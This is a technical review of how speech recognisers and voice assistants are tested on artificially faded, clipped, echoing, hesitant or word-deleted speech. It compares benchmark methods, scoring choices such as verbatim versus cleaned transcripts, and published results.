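A live assistant can't average loudness over a sentence that the user hasn't finished. *CleanMel* (2025), a system that cleans up spectrograms of noisy speech, switches to a running normalisation for this reason. A running average lags behind a slow fade. The sliding-window version in the PyTorch toolkit averages over 600 frames (about six seconds) by default, so it would remove only about half of the drift from a five-second utterance with a steady fade. Per-channel energy normalisation, which divides each band by a running average of its own recent energy, can react faster. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) proposes a version of it for Whisper.

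### The 2% fade in decibels

Jaiswal and Mower Provost imitate a user moving away by reducing loudness by 2% a second, which is a very small change. If loudness means amplitude, five seconds leave 0.98⁵ = 0.904 of the original, a loss of 0.88 dB. Subtracting 2% of the starting level each second instead leaves 0.90, a loss of 0.92 dB. If loudness means power, a 10% cut is 0.5 dB. If it means perceived loudness, which roughly halves with every 10 dB drop, a 10% cut is 1.5 dB.

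These numbers are close to the smallest difference people can hear. In 1977, Jesteadt, Wier and Green found that listeners could just tell two tones apart when their levels differed by about 1.5 dB for very faint tones and 0.5 dB for loud ones. Those listeners heard two short tones in quick succession. Someone listening to a faded sentence would have to notice a change of 0.9 dB spread over five seconds, in speech whose level changes by far more than that between a stressed vowel and the consonant after it. Most people probably wouldn't hear the fade, so it is unsurprising that listeners mostly heard the same emotion afterwards. We can learn little from their answers about how a voice sounds when the speaker really walks away.

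Walking away from a microphone lowers the sound level much faster than the 2% fade. Sound travelling straight from mouth to microphone loses 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so going from 0.5 m to 2 m lowers its level by 20·log₁₀(4) = 12 dB. That takes about a second at an ordinary walking pace, while the 2% fade, compounded, would take 69 seconds. Starting from 0.5 m, a loss of 0.9 dB corresponds to moving back five or six centimetres, which is closer to shifting in a chair than to walking away.

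The fade also leaves out how the balance between direct sound and echo changes with distance. Echo, the sound that reaches the microphone after bouncing off walls and furniture, is about equally strong everywhere in a room. Suppose it matches the direct sound at 1 m, which is plausible for a living room. The direct sound then carries four times the energy of the echo at 0.5 m but only a quarter at 2 m. Between those distances, echo grows from 20% of the speech energy to 80%, and the total falls by 6 dB instead of the 12 dB it would fall without echo. A fade scales direct sound and echo together, so their ratio stays the same.

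Fading a finished recording lowers the background noise, such as a fridge's hum, along with the voice, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. When a person walks away from the microphone, only the voice gets quieter. Fading the clean speech by 6 to 12 dB and then adding the noise would imitate this more closely, though it would still leave out the echo.

A model whose scores don't drop under the 2% fade has passed a very easy test. A later section covers how much the fade lowers emotion recognisers' scores.

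### Volume and clipping

Speech Robust Bench errs in the other direction, with a gain condition that multiplies recordings by 10, 20, 30 or 40 (20 to 32 dB). Shah and colleagues apply the gain with the toolkit's volume function, which multiplies the samples and then clips them at −1 and 1, so for speech at any normal recording level the condition tests how models handle clipping.

*Neyshekar* (2026), a collection of 62,279 Persian recordings that volunteers made on their own devices, gives an idea of normal levels. The median speech level is 21.2 dB below the loudest value the file can hold. Amplifying such a clip 10× would put its average level just under that ceiling and its peaks well over it, and at 40× even the average would be 11 dB over. Clipping is rare and mild in the collection. About 3.4% of clips contain a flattened stretch of three or more samples, and only 0.62% have more than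 a thousandth of their length at the ceiling. The volunteers were reading prompts and had been asked to find a quiet place, so people shouting at a party would clip more often, but 40× is still far from anything a phone normally records.

In the same collection, the middle half of the recordings spans about 8 dB in overall loudness, and the extremes are 50 dB apart. A recogniser has to cope with constant gains of this size in ordinary use.

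The automatic quality ratings in Speech Robust Bench support the clipping interpretation, since a pure volume change should hardly affect them. The combined difficulty score for gain rises from 50.0 at 10× to 80.7 at 40×. The score at 10× is close to that for white noise 30 dB below the voice (52.4), and the score at 40× falls between those for white noise 20 dB (75.6) and 10 dB (90.5) below the voice.

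Shah and colleagues report speech recognition results for a group of distortions that combines gain with lower sampling rates and filters that remove the bass or treble. The normalised rise in errors on English was 8.7% for the best Parakeet model from NVIDIA, 12.7% for Whisper large, 39.5% for a large wav2vec 2.0 model and 88.8% for Whisper base. Whisper large easily led the group containing speed and pitch changes, but it trails two Parakeet models here. Clipping can't explain all of the errors, because losing the treble also makes consonants much harder to recognise. The wav2vec 2.0 result is at least consistent with the arithmetic above, in which dividing by the standard deviation corrects a volume change but doesn't repair flattened waves.

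Voice assistants seem to tolerate plain volume changes well. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested several assistants on spoken questions, varying one property of the speech at a time. For the volume test, it used Google's text-to-speech service to synthesise open-ended questions at a range of volumes, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 5. Scores stayed fairly steady over a wide range and dropped only when the volume was exceptionally low. At such volumes, Whisper's fixed floor and the rounding of tiny sample values might begin to erase soft sounds.

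Most of these assistants use a Whisper encoder, so their steadiness comes largely from Whisper. It is also weak evidence of how well they handle people who speak softly. Turning down a synthetic voice in software hardly changes its signal-to-noise ratio, because there is no room noise behind it, whereas a soft-spoken person in a kitchen has to be heard over the background noise.

VoiceBench has a separate clipping test, in which the assistants with Whisper encoders held up about equally well. The strongest system was a simple pipeline that transcribes the question with Whisper and passes the text to a language model, and the weakest was VITA, which has its own encoder. Chen and colleagues suspect that transcribing first acts as a kind of noise removal. Their "far-field" test only filters out high frequencies, on the grounds that air and reflections weaken them, and doesn't change the level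 or add echo. Over two metres, air removes only about 0.2 dB at 8,000 Hz, so the filter may better represent a voice turned away from the microphone or coming from the next room than one across the table.

### Separating level from echo

In *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami (2026) added simulated room echo to audiobook recordings and ran Whisper small on 1,500 utterances with and without it. The echo raised WER from 5.20% to 7.70%. Goswami then set all the echoing files to the same loudness and tested a subset of 500. WER was 8.00% (95% confidence interval 6.57 to 9.58), so evening out the level made no detectable difference. Adding white noise 10 to 15 dB below the speech raised WER to 30.95%.

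The loudness comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the 7.70% comes from all 1,500 utterances. It also covers constant level differences between files, not drift within a file. Still, it suggests that Whisper has learned to ignore the offset that its front end doesn't remove. The balance of direct sound and echo mattered much more. WER stayed near the clean figure when the direct sound was over 10 dB stronger than the echo, and rose most steeply once the echo was the stronger of the two. In the living-room example, walking from 0.5 m to 2 m lowers that balance from +6 dB to −6 dB, which is in the range where WER rose most steeply.

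Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, come closest to testing an actual walk. They recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then computed how the speech would sound in 14 furnished rooms with noise. Most of the team works for the company that makes the simulator, but they also checked it against real measurements from an office, and average WER was 27.7% on the simulated versions and 29.0% on the measured ones. For the 15 best recognisers, mean WER was as follows:

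| Condition | Speaker still | Speaker moving |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, close to the microphone | 4.4% | – |
| Speech at least 14 dB above the noise | 10.1% | 11.5% |
| Speech 8 to 12 dB above the noise | 20.5% | 23.2% |
| Speech at most 6 dB above the noise | 41.3% | 43.5% |

The living-room walk makes the speech 6 dB quieter, which would lower a signal-to-noise ratio of 16 dB to 10 dB. In these results, that drop roughly doubles the error rate, from 10.1% to 20.5%.

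Movement by itself does much less harm. In the moving conditions, the voice's level and echo change as it travels along a path for six seconds. This added between 1.3 and 2.7 points, with the largest penalty in moderate noise. Saini and colleagues had expected the penalty to grow as the noise got worse, and they suggest that heavy noise hides the effect of movement. They matched still and moving speech by noise band, not by utterance, so the small differences between the three penalties may not mean much. This matching also means the penalty excludes the main harm from walking away, which is that the voice gets quieter relative to the noise.

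The smallest Whisper models did worst when noise nearly masked the speech. Whisper base reached a WER of 117% and Whisper tiny 137%, mainly because they invented sentences or repeated phrases during noisy or very quiet stretches. A deep fade in a noisy room produces stretches like these at the end of a request, so a recogniser could add words after the speaker has finished.

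## Inserting fillers and pauses

A filler adds an unplanned sound, and a pause adds silence. Both are disfluencies, or interruptions of fluent speech, as are repetitions ("the, the heating") and self-corrections ("the heating, no, the lights"). Someone who says "Turn off the heating and, um, lock the front door" still wants both things done, so an assistant should do both. It is less clear whether a transcript should include the "um". A live assistant also has to decide, while the speaker hesitates, whether the request is over.

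### Making someone hesitate

The most controlled method is to splice a hesitation into a fluent recording, which leaves the rest of the speech unchanged. Jaiswal and Mower Provost inserted an "uh" or "umm" from the same speaker into the middle of a sentence, either alone or with a long pause on each side. To place it, software needs the start and end times of each word. Forced alignment can provide these by matching the recording to its known transcript.

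However, the surrounding words come from someone who wasn't hesitating. People about to say "um" often stretch the word before it, but in a fluent recording the "and" runs straight into "lock". The spliced filler also has the pitch, loudness and room sound of the sentence it came from. If the software fills the pauses with pure digital silence, the hum of the room cuts out and returns, which doesn't happen in a real pause. A model's errors may therefore come from these joins rather than from the hesitation.

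Testers can avoid the joins by writing the filler into the text and having a speech synthesiser read it. Liu and colleagues did this for VocalBench-DF, using 2,300 general-knowledge questions and a range of synthetic voices, so every disfluent question has a fluent version. But the fillers are placed at random, whereas people tend to hesitate before a difficult word or at the start of a phrase. A synthesiser may also read "um" as smoothly as any other word.

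They made pauses differently, by inserting silence between words in the finished audio, at three levels of severity. At the mild level, the probability of a pause is 0.3 and each pause lasts 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. At the severe level, the probability is 0.7 and each pause lasts 0.3 to 0.9 seconds. "What is the capital of France?" has five gaps between words. If the probability applies to each gap, the mild level adds about half a second of silence on average and the severe level adds about two seconds, which roughly doubles the length of the question.

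The third method is to record people. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 100 spoken requests from 12 people, mostly on built-in microphones in ordinary rooms. They labelled five kinds of disfluency: fillers, pauses, hesitations (fillers combined with repetition), false starts and self-corrections. They also recorded 30 seconds of each speaker's own room to play after the request, in place of digital silence.

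These hesitations have natural timing and intonation, although the speakers were acting out scenarios. However, nobody recorded the same requests without the disfluencies, so if a model does badly on requests with pauses, those requests may have been harder for other reasons. Having each speaker record every request twice, once fluently and once hesitantly, would largely solve this problem.

### Whether "um" belongs in the transcript

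The WER depends on whether the reference transcript keeps the "um" (verbatim) or leaves it out (cleaned). Suppose that, given the request with the filler, one recogniser writes the "um", another omits it, and a third transcribes it as "I'm". The verbatim reference has ten words and the cleaned one has nine.

| Recogniser's output | WER, verbatim reference | WER, cleaned reference | WER after deleting fillers from both texts |
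|---|---|---|---|
| "…heating and um lock the front door" | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| "…heating and lock the front door" | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| "…heating and I'm lock the front door" | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Mishearing the "um" adds as many errors as leaving it out when scored against the verbatim reference, and as many as transcribing it correctly when scored against the cleaned one. Only the last column separates the real mistake from the two acceptable transcripts. Many tests use a program called a normaliser to tidy both texts before scoring. The English normaliser published with Whisper deletes "uh" and "um", so the resulting scores don't measure how well a recogniser transcribes fillers. It leaves repeated words and self-corrections in place, so how those are scored still depends on the reference.

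Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, measured how much the choice between verbatim and cleaned transcripts changes published results. They scored the two kinds of transcript against each other for the same recordings. Both contained the same content words, but the WER between them was 3.7% on a set of TED talks and 12.1% on recorded meetings. Whisper's WER on the talks was 5.7% or 7.3%, depending on the reference, but it lost 3.8% of the content words either way.

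Wagner and colleagues attribute about 60% of Whisper's reported WER on the meetings to transcription style. That share is probably somewhat too high, because they subtract only missing content words from the WER and count the rest as style, including any words Whisper invented.

Recognisers often detect fillers that they don't write down. Wagner and colleagues froze all of a Whisper model's weights and used English recordings to train only a few new control tokens, which select either a verbatim or a cleaned transcript. When they tested the model on German, its F1 score for disfluencies, which combines the share of disfluencies it found with the share of its detections that were correct, rose from 10% to 79%, so the model must already have been able to represent them. Whisper was trained on a mix of verbatim and cleaned transcripts. When Wagner and colleagues trained models on such mixtures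 without control tokens, the models wrote down some disfluencies and dropped others unpredictably.

Commercial dictation services now let users choose whether to remove fillers, repetitions and self-corrections, and this setting can change which service appears best. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven current recognisers on English messages that one person read aloud. The reader repeated and corrected some words, so the researchers made two references, one of the script and one of what the reader said.

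| System and setting | WER against the script | WER against what the reader said |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, verbatim | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, clean-up | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2, verbatim | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2, clean-up | 5.1% | 4.5% |

When scored against the script, Gemini does much better with its clean-up setting than with its verbatim setting. When scored against the spoken words, it does slightly worse with clean-up, though that gap is within the margin of error. ElevenLabs does better with clean-up on both, which is odd because verbatim output should be closer to what the reader said. Mansoor and colleagues, whose company makes dictation software, conclude that most of the extra words in ElevenLabs' verbatim output were never spoken. But their reference for the spoken words leaves out fillers, and ElevenLabs writes fillers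 by default, so some of those extra words may be an "um" that the reader did say.

### Text invented during pauses

Whisper sometimes produces text for pauses, where there is nothing to transcribe. The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study of Whisper's transcripts of over 13,000 clips. The speakers either had aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, or belonged to a comparison group. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence.

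In one example from Koenecke and colleagues, a hesitant speaker said that "the boy was going to, I'm not sure exactly, take the umbrella". Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added lines about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. Whisper invented text more often for people whose recordings contained a larger share of time without speech, which is typical of aphasia. The average rate of 1% therefore understates the risk for people who pause a lot.

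That study was observational, and people who pause a lot may also have other speech habits that make their speech harder for Whisper to transcribe. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) is closer to a controlled test because it added silence and other non-speech sounds to recordings of speech. Both led Whisper to invent text. The position and length of the non-speech sounds mattered, and Whisper invented text noticeably more often once a file exceeded 30 seconds. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so a longer file can include a window with little or no speech. Changing the decoding settings helped only a little.

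Newer versions of Whisper have reduced the problem but not solved it. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested several Whisper models on 42 clips of faint room noise with no speech. Large-v2 wrote words on 85.7% of the clips, large-v3 on 61.9%, and the smaller turbo version on 59.5%. All three wrote at least a full stop on every clip. These rates don't carry over to pauses within a sentence, where the words on either side give the model context. Zolkepli attributes the invented words to Whisper falling back on text that was common in its training data when the audio gives it little information, and this explanation would also apply to pauses.

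Recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also invent text. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people check the output of seven leading recognisers, three of them from NVIDIA, on real recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of clips. Barański and colleagues picked the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so ordinary rates would be far lower. The phrases that every model invented included "you", "okay" and "thank you".

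Developers have two main remedies for text invented during silence, and each can damage the transcription of hesitant speech. One is to put a voice activity detector, which decides whether audio contains speech, in front of the recogniser and discard the silent parts. Mansoor and colleagues found that this stopped a Whisper setup from writing text on silent clips, but raised its WER on whispered English from 10.1% to 51.4%, mostly because the detector discarded speech. With a different detector, the WER rose only to 10.7%, but the setup still invented text on two of the ten silent clips. Someone who trails off quietly mid-sentence could lose words in the same way.

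The other remedy is to train the model on silence and noise with empty transcripts. One Malay version of Whisper trained partly on such audio wrote words on only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it had learned to write less in general and deleted all the speech in 58% of clips where a speaker repeated something. Zolkepli therefore also trained Whisper on clips in which a synthetic voice says phrases like "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases that were actually spoken, up from 69.8%.

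### Speech LLMs and hesitant questions

Tests of speech LLMs avoid the transcript problem because a model can ignore a filler and still give the right answer. Liu and colleagues divide each model's accuracy on disfluent speech by its accuracy on fluent speech, so a score of 0.90 means that the model lost a tenth of its correct answers. They tested 22 speech LLMs and a pipeline in which Whisper transcribed the question and GPT-4o answered it.

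| Disfluency | Average of 22 speech LLMs | Range | Whisper + GPT-4o | Listeners' rating of clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers | 0.89 | 0.70–0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Pauses | 0.90 | 0.81–0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Repeated sounds and words | 0.76 | 0.53–0.94 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Self-correction | 0.74 | 0.18–0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When fillers or pauses were added, the average model lost about a tenth of its correct answers, and the best models lost almost none. OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio kept 99% of its accuracy on both. The models with the largest relative losses were weak to begin with. Mini-Omni kept 70% of its accuracy with fillers, but it had answered only 11% of the fluent questions correctly, so it lost about three percentage points.

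The last column comes from the listening check mentioned in the first section. The raters judged only whether the meaning was clear and didn't answer the questions, so the column doesn't measure human accuracy.

Repetition has the largest effect of the first three, and nearly all of it comes from repeated sounds. When Liu and colleagues tested the types separately, repeating whole words ("France, France") left models at 0.95, repeating the first sound of a word ("ca-ca-capital") brought them down to 0.72, and repeating sounds anywhere in a word brought them down to 0.65. Repeating a sound in the middle of a word breaks up the pattern that identifies it, which repeating the whole word does not. The pipeline had the same weakness, falling to 0.58 when the repeated sounds were frequent. A benchmark that inserts only "um" would miss this weakness, which matters a great deal to people who stutter.

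The amount of hesitation also affected scores. On pauses, Whisper with GPT-4o scored 0.99 at the mild level and 0.88 at the severe one. Replacing Whisper with wav2vec 2.0 lowered those scores to 0.89 and 0.66, although the two pipelines scored about the same on fillers. The reason for the gap on pauses isn't obvious, since a silence contains nothing to mishear. The abrupt edges of an inserted silence may be unfamiliar to wav2vec 2.0, in which case the test partly measures sensitivity to splicing.

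### Answering too early

In VocalBench-DF the model receives the whole question before it answers, so a pause can't make it reply too soon. Full-duplex assistants, which listen and speak at the same time, have to decide during a silence whether the speaker is hesitating or has finished the request. Lin and colleagues played their recordings live to six such systems. The requests required tool use, such as calling a flight search function, and the assistant succeeded only if it called exactly the right functions with all the right details.

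| System | All requests | With fillers | With pauses | With self-corrections | Spoke before the user finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 62% | 56% | 59% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 59% | 50% | 35% | 19.2% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 62% | 44% | 47% | 14.1% |
| Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthetic voice | 45% | 45% | 44% | 18% | 33.0% |
| Grok | 43% | 48% | 33% | 29% | 25.5% |
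| Ultravox | 41% | 41% | 33% | 35% | 47.9% |

Every system did at least as well on requests with fillers as on its requests overall. This suggests that "um" on its own is a minor problem, but it doesn't show that fillers help, because there is no fluent version of each request to compare with. Pauses were harder for every system, although only slightly so for the pipeline. In the figures from Lin and colleagues, pauses were the weakest category only for GPT-Realtime, although they describe them as the weakest for most systems. Grok, Gemini Live 3.1 and the pipeline did worst on self-corrections. Each group has only about 10 to 30 requests, so a single request can move a score by three to ten points.

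One request shows how the timing causes errors. The user asked for flights to Rome on June 1, then changed this to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome more than two seconds before the user had finished. The pipeline also searched for Rome, because Whisper had already finalised its transcript of the first part. Only GPT-Realtime got both changes right.

The pipeline scored 18% on self-corrections, while a similar pipeline scored 0.99 in VocalBench-DF. The tasks differ, and a trivia question is easier than a chain of function calls. But in VocalBench-DF, Whisper receives the correction before it produces any text, so GPT-4o gets both versions and can tell which one the speaker meant. In a live system, GPT-4o may never receive the correction. The low score seems to come more from committing early than from failing to understand "no, wait".

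Waiting longer would avoid many of these errors but slow the replies. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest system, finishing its task 4.3 seconds after the user stopped speaking, compared with 6.9 for GPT-Realtime and 10.1 for the pipeline. It also gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests, although it had called functions in most of those cases.

Newer results are consistent with this. In September 2026, *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* compared systems on the same benchmark, and GPT-Realtime was still the best full-duplex speech model on almost every measure. In November, *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested pauses on their own by cutting synthetic sentences in two and putting 1.5 seconds of silence between the halves. A system passes if it says nothing during the gap, not even "mhm", and answers afterwards. OpenAI's newer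 GPT-Live passed on 21 to 23 of the 30 sentences. The count is a range because GPT-Live's audio stream has no timestamps, which makes it uncertain when its speech started.

Even that score may be too high. He and colleagues time replies by when the user would hear them, and GPT-Live's replies arrived with a delay of about 1.5 seconds. If its server started to answer half a second into the pause, the user would hear the answer only after starting the second half of the sentence, and the rule wouldn't count it as interrupting the pause. When He and colleagues removed the delay from all their timing tests, GPT-Live's combined score fell from 86% to 56%.

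A fixed silence threshold can't handle a long pause in the middle of a sentence. The pipeline that He and colleagues built for comparison treats half a second of silence as the end of the user's turn, so it takes the first half of the sentence for a complete request. Some of the severe pauses in VocalBench-DF, which last up to 0.9 seconds, would also exceed that limit, but the benchmark's results wouldn't show this.

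### Deleting disfluencies and nothing else

Many voice systems pass a transcript to an ordinary LLM, which has to interpret the text despite the hesitations. *Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones* (Teleki, Janjur and colleagues, 2025) tests this step alone with a benchmark called DRES. LLMs were given accurate transcripts of American telephone conversations in which annotators had marked every disfluency, and had to remove the disfluencies without changing any other words. The transcripts include every "uh", so the results don't depend on whether a speech recogniser catches them.

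In "Turn off, uh, turn off the heating and, you know, lock the front door", five words should be removed, namely the first "turn off", "uh" and "you know". A model that returns "Turn off the heating and, you know, lock the front door" has deleted three words, all correctly, so its precision (the share of its deletions that were right) is 100% and its recall (the share of disfluent words it removed) is 60%. A model that returns "Turn off heating, lock front door" has removed all five disfluent words plus three fluent ones, so its recall is 100% and its precision 63%. Their F1 scores are close, at 75% and 77%, even though the first model leaves disfluent words in and the second removes words that should stay.

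Teleki and colleagues found that models fall into consistent groups by how much they delete and how accurately. OpenAI's GPT-4o models kept precision and recall fairly balanced. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning, such as o4-mini, tended to delete too much, while many small models deleted too little or deleted the wrong words. Larger models in a family usually scored higher but made the same kinds of errors as the smaller ones. Most models also did better on short passages of about four sentences than on a whole conversation. They handled restarted phrases well but had more trouble with "uh", "um" and "you know", which earlier systems built specifically for the task had removed easily.

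For an assistant that acts on commands, they recommend a model that deletes too little over one that deletes too much, because a leftover "you know" is harmless but losing the word "front" could leave the wrong door unlocked.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 by about 22 points, to the mid-90s, and that of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by about 23. Both models got worse at other tasks. The paper lists a loss of 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and of 0.25 for the Llama model on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. These losses appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make them 35 and 25 points. A model with losses that large might still be useful for cleaning transcripts, but it would be a poor choice for answering users' questions in an assistant.

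### What "um" tells a listener

All these tests reward a model for ignoring fillers, but people use fillers to work out what a speaker means. In *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (2002), Clark and Fox Tree argued that English speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a longer one, which tells the listener to wait. An assistant could use an "um" to tell a hesitation from the end of a request, and so interrupt less often.

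Fillers also signal doubt. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The feeling of another's knowing*, found that when people hesitated before answering general-knowledge questions, listeners were less confident that they knew the answer. Teleki and colleagues cite this work when they warn about misreading disfluencies in court evidence and medical records. If a patient says "Um… yes" when asked whether they have taken today's tablets, the doctor has a reason to ask again, which is lost if a cleaned transcript reads "Yes". Wagner and colleagues add that patterns of disfluency help clinicians recognise neurological and speech disorders. Fillers with long pauses can also change the emotion that people hear in a voice.

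An "um" can be a sign that the speaker is unsure, and a pipeline that deletes it before passing text to an LLM removes that sign. A speech LLM receives the audio and could in principle detect the doubt, but a benchmark that scores only the answer doesn't reward it for checking whether the user is sure. Transcription can also keep the fillers when they are needed. With control tokens like those of Wagner and colleagues, one recogniser can produce a cleaned transcript for an email and a verbatim one for a clinician from the same recording.

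## Dropping whole words

Unlike adding fillers or pauses, dropping a word removes audio from the recording, and with it the only direct evidence that anyone said the word. A recogniser can then leave the word out or fill it in from the rest of the sentence.

### Removing a word from a recording

Testers use forced alignment to find the word, as they do when inserting a filler. Suppose the sentence is "I put the cup on a table" and the aligner places "the" between 0.42 and 0.54 seconds. Software deletes those 120 milliseconds of audio and joins "put" to "cup" with a short crossfade.

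Overwriting the 120 milliseconds with zeros or noise, rather than cutting them, keeps the timing. Zeros leave a silent gap, which imitates a connection that dropped out, and noise imitates a cough or a slammed door that covered the word. A cut imitates a speaker who never said the word.

Removing exactly one word is difficult because neighbouring sounds overlap. During the vowel of "the", the tongue is already moving towards the "c" of "cup", so a trace of "cup" remains if only that word is cut. Aligners also misplace boundaries, and an error of 20 or 30 milliseconds is large for an "a" that may last only 50 milliseconds. Testers therefore often remove more than the aligner marks. In *Looking Enhances Listening*, Srinivasan, Sanabria and Metze (2020) extended each cut by a quarter of the word's length at both ends. They then put in a fixed half-second of silence or noise, so that the length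 of the gap gave no clue to the word. A wide margin can clip the neighbouring words and cause errors on words the tester meant to keep.

*Exploratory Evaluation of Speech Content Masking* (Williams, Pizzi and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of removing words from the same studio recordings, with the aim of hiding private words such as names. It scores four recognisers against transcripts without the hidden words.

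| Recogniser | Unaltered speech | Words cut out | Words replaced by noise | Words played backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 1.2% | 7.7% | 9.3% | 24.7% |
| Whisper base | 4.2% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 32.2% |
| SpeechBrain, transformer language model | 10.5% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 36.4% |
| SpeechBrain, recurrent language model | 13.9% | 20.6% | 22.9% | 37.5% |

Cutting words out added between six and seven points to every recogniser's WER, regardless of its original accuracy. Noise added slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reversed words raised WER by far the most, probably because they still sound like speech and the recognisers tried to turn them into words. The test can't show how many of the extra errors were missing words that the recognisers restored and how many were errors in neighbouring words. It also understates the worst failures, because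 Williams and colleagues excluded any transcript more than 30 characters longer than its reference.

### Six words that are usually safe to lose

Jaiswal and Mower Provost drop only what they call non-essential words, from the set "a", "the", "an", "so", "like" and "and". Most sentences keep their meaning, but the words are matched by spelling without regard to grammar, so the method sometimes drops a word the sentence needs. "I like the car" becomes "I car", which has lost its verb. "I think so" becomes "I think", and "two and a half" becomes "two half". The most awkward results still sound like good English, as when "I have a few friends" becomes "I have few friends", which means nearly the opposite.

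"So" and "like" also convey emotion, as in "I'm so tired". This is a drawback in a test built for emotional speech, although listeners mostly heard the same emotion after the words were removed.

A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, would spare the verb "like". In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a tagger to test speech LLMs. They tag a transcript of the audio, then mask one randomly chosen word from categories such as determiners, conjunctions, pronouns and particles. Standard tagging schemes for English label "not" as a particle, so the method could turn "do not lock the door" into "do lock the door". Prepositions are also on the list, and masking one could hide whether a flight is to or from Rome. Someone still has to check that the shortened sentences keep their meaning.

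### Two references, two opposite scores

Cutting "the" and "a" from "I put the cup on a table" leaves five of the seven words audible.

| Recogniser's output | WER against the original 7 words | WER against the 5 audible words |
|---|---|---|
| "I put the cup on a table" | 0% | 40% |
| "I put cup on table" | 29% | 0% |
| "I put my cup on the table" | 29% | 40% |

As with the heating request in the first section, the recogniser that restores both words scores better against the original reference, while the one that writes only what is audible scores better against the shortened reference. If a paper reports that dropping words raised WER by ten points but doesn't name the reference, readers can't tell whether its recogniser got worse at using context or at following the audio.

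The third recogniser filled both gaps with wrong words, and neither score singles it out. Against the original it ties with the literal transcript, and against the audible words it ties with the correct restoration. The general case shows why. Suppose the tester cuts k words out of N, and the recogniser restores r of them correctly, puts a wrong word in w of the gaps, and makes e other errors. Then:

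WER against the original = (k − r + e) / N

WER against the audible words = (r + w + e) / (N − k)

The first formula doesn't contain w, and the second adds r and w together. The recovery rate that Srinivasan and colleagues report solves this problem. It is the share of masked words that the recogniser transcribes correctly, or r/k. With all three numbers, a reader can work out r, then e, then w, and so tell good restoration from invention, but few tests publish all three.

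### What people do with a missing sound

People fill gaps too, often without noticing. In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970), Warren removed 120 milliseconds from a recorded sentence, enough to take out the first "s" of "legislatures" and the edges of the sounds beside it, and spliced in a cough of the same length. Nineteen of 20 students said no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong sound. None could say where the cough had been. Their median error was five sounds, and half placed the cough outside the word. Graduate students and staff who knew what Warren had done still heard the "s".

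This effect, called phonemic restoration, depends on the sentence. Only one sound makes an English word out of "legi_latures", but several can come before "ite". Warren describes an unpublished experiment in which a cough came just before "ite". When the rest of the sentence was about snarling dogs, listeners clearly heard "bite" or "fight".

Listeners notice a missing speech sound more often when silence replaces it than when another sound does. In *Speech perception and phonemic restorations* (1971), Warren and Obusek played the same sentence four times to groups of 20 students, with various sounds or a silent gap in place of the "s". On the first hearing, 95% of the cough group thought nothing was missing, compared with 65% of the silence group. By the fourth hearing, the cough group was still at 95%, while the silence group had fallen to 30%. The silence group located the gap and recognised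 that a sound was missing in 24 of 80 attempts, compared with 1 of 560 across the seven groups that heard a sound in the gap. One of those seven groups knew in advance that a cough had replaced part of the sentence, but none of its 20 members located it on the first hearing.

Warren's explanation is that a cough could be hiding a sound, while a silence in the middle of speech normally comes from the speaker. Listeners also need to notice short silences because they help identify speech sounds such as "t", which starts with a brief closure of the mouth. Direct brain recordings support the idea that listeners really hear the missing sound. According to *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* (2016), auditory cortex on both sides of the brain restores the sound in real time, and earlier activity in a left frontal language area predicts which word the listener will report.

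Noise also helps people understand speech with gaps much longer than a single "s". *Phonemic restoration of interrupted locally time-reversed speech* reviews an earlier experiment in which gaps of 333 milliseconds, about the length of a word, regularly interrupted the speech. Filling the gaps with noise as loud as the speech raised the intelligibility of sentences by 15%. Noise didn't help with a list of unrelated words, which gave listeners no context for filling the gaps.

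If asked to write the sentence down, Warren's 19 students would presumably have written "legislatures" in full, which is wrong by the literal standard of the last table. But competent human transcribers restore words that noise has covered. A clean cut, however, leaves neither noise nor a gap, so odd grammar is the listener's only sign that something is missing.

### What recognisers do with a missing word

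Speech recognisers learn to fill in missing words if those words are silenced in the training recordings but kept in the transcripts. Srinivasan and colleagues used recordings of people speaking captions for photographs, and silenced the 100 most common nouns in both the training and test recordings. Their recogniser restored 46.0% of the silenced nouns.

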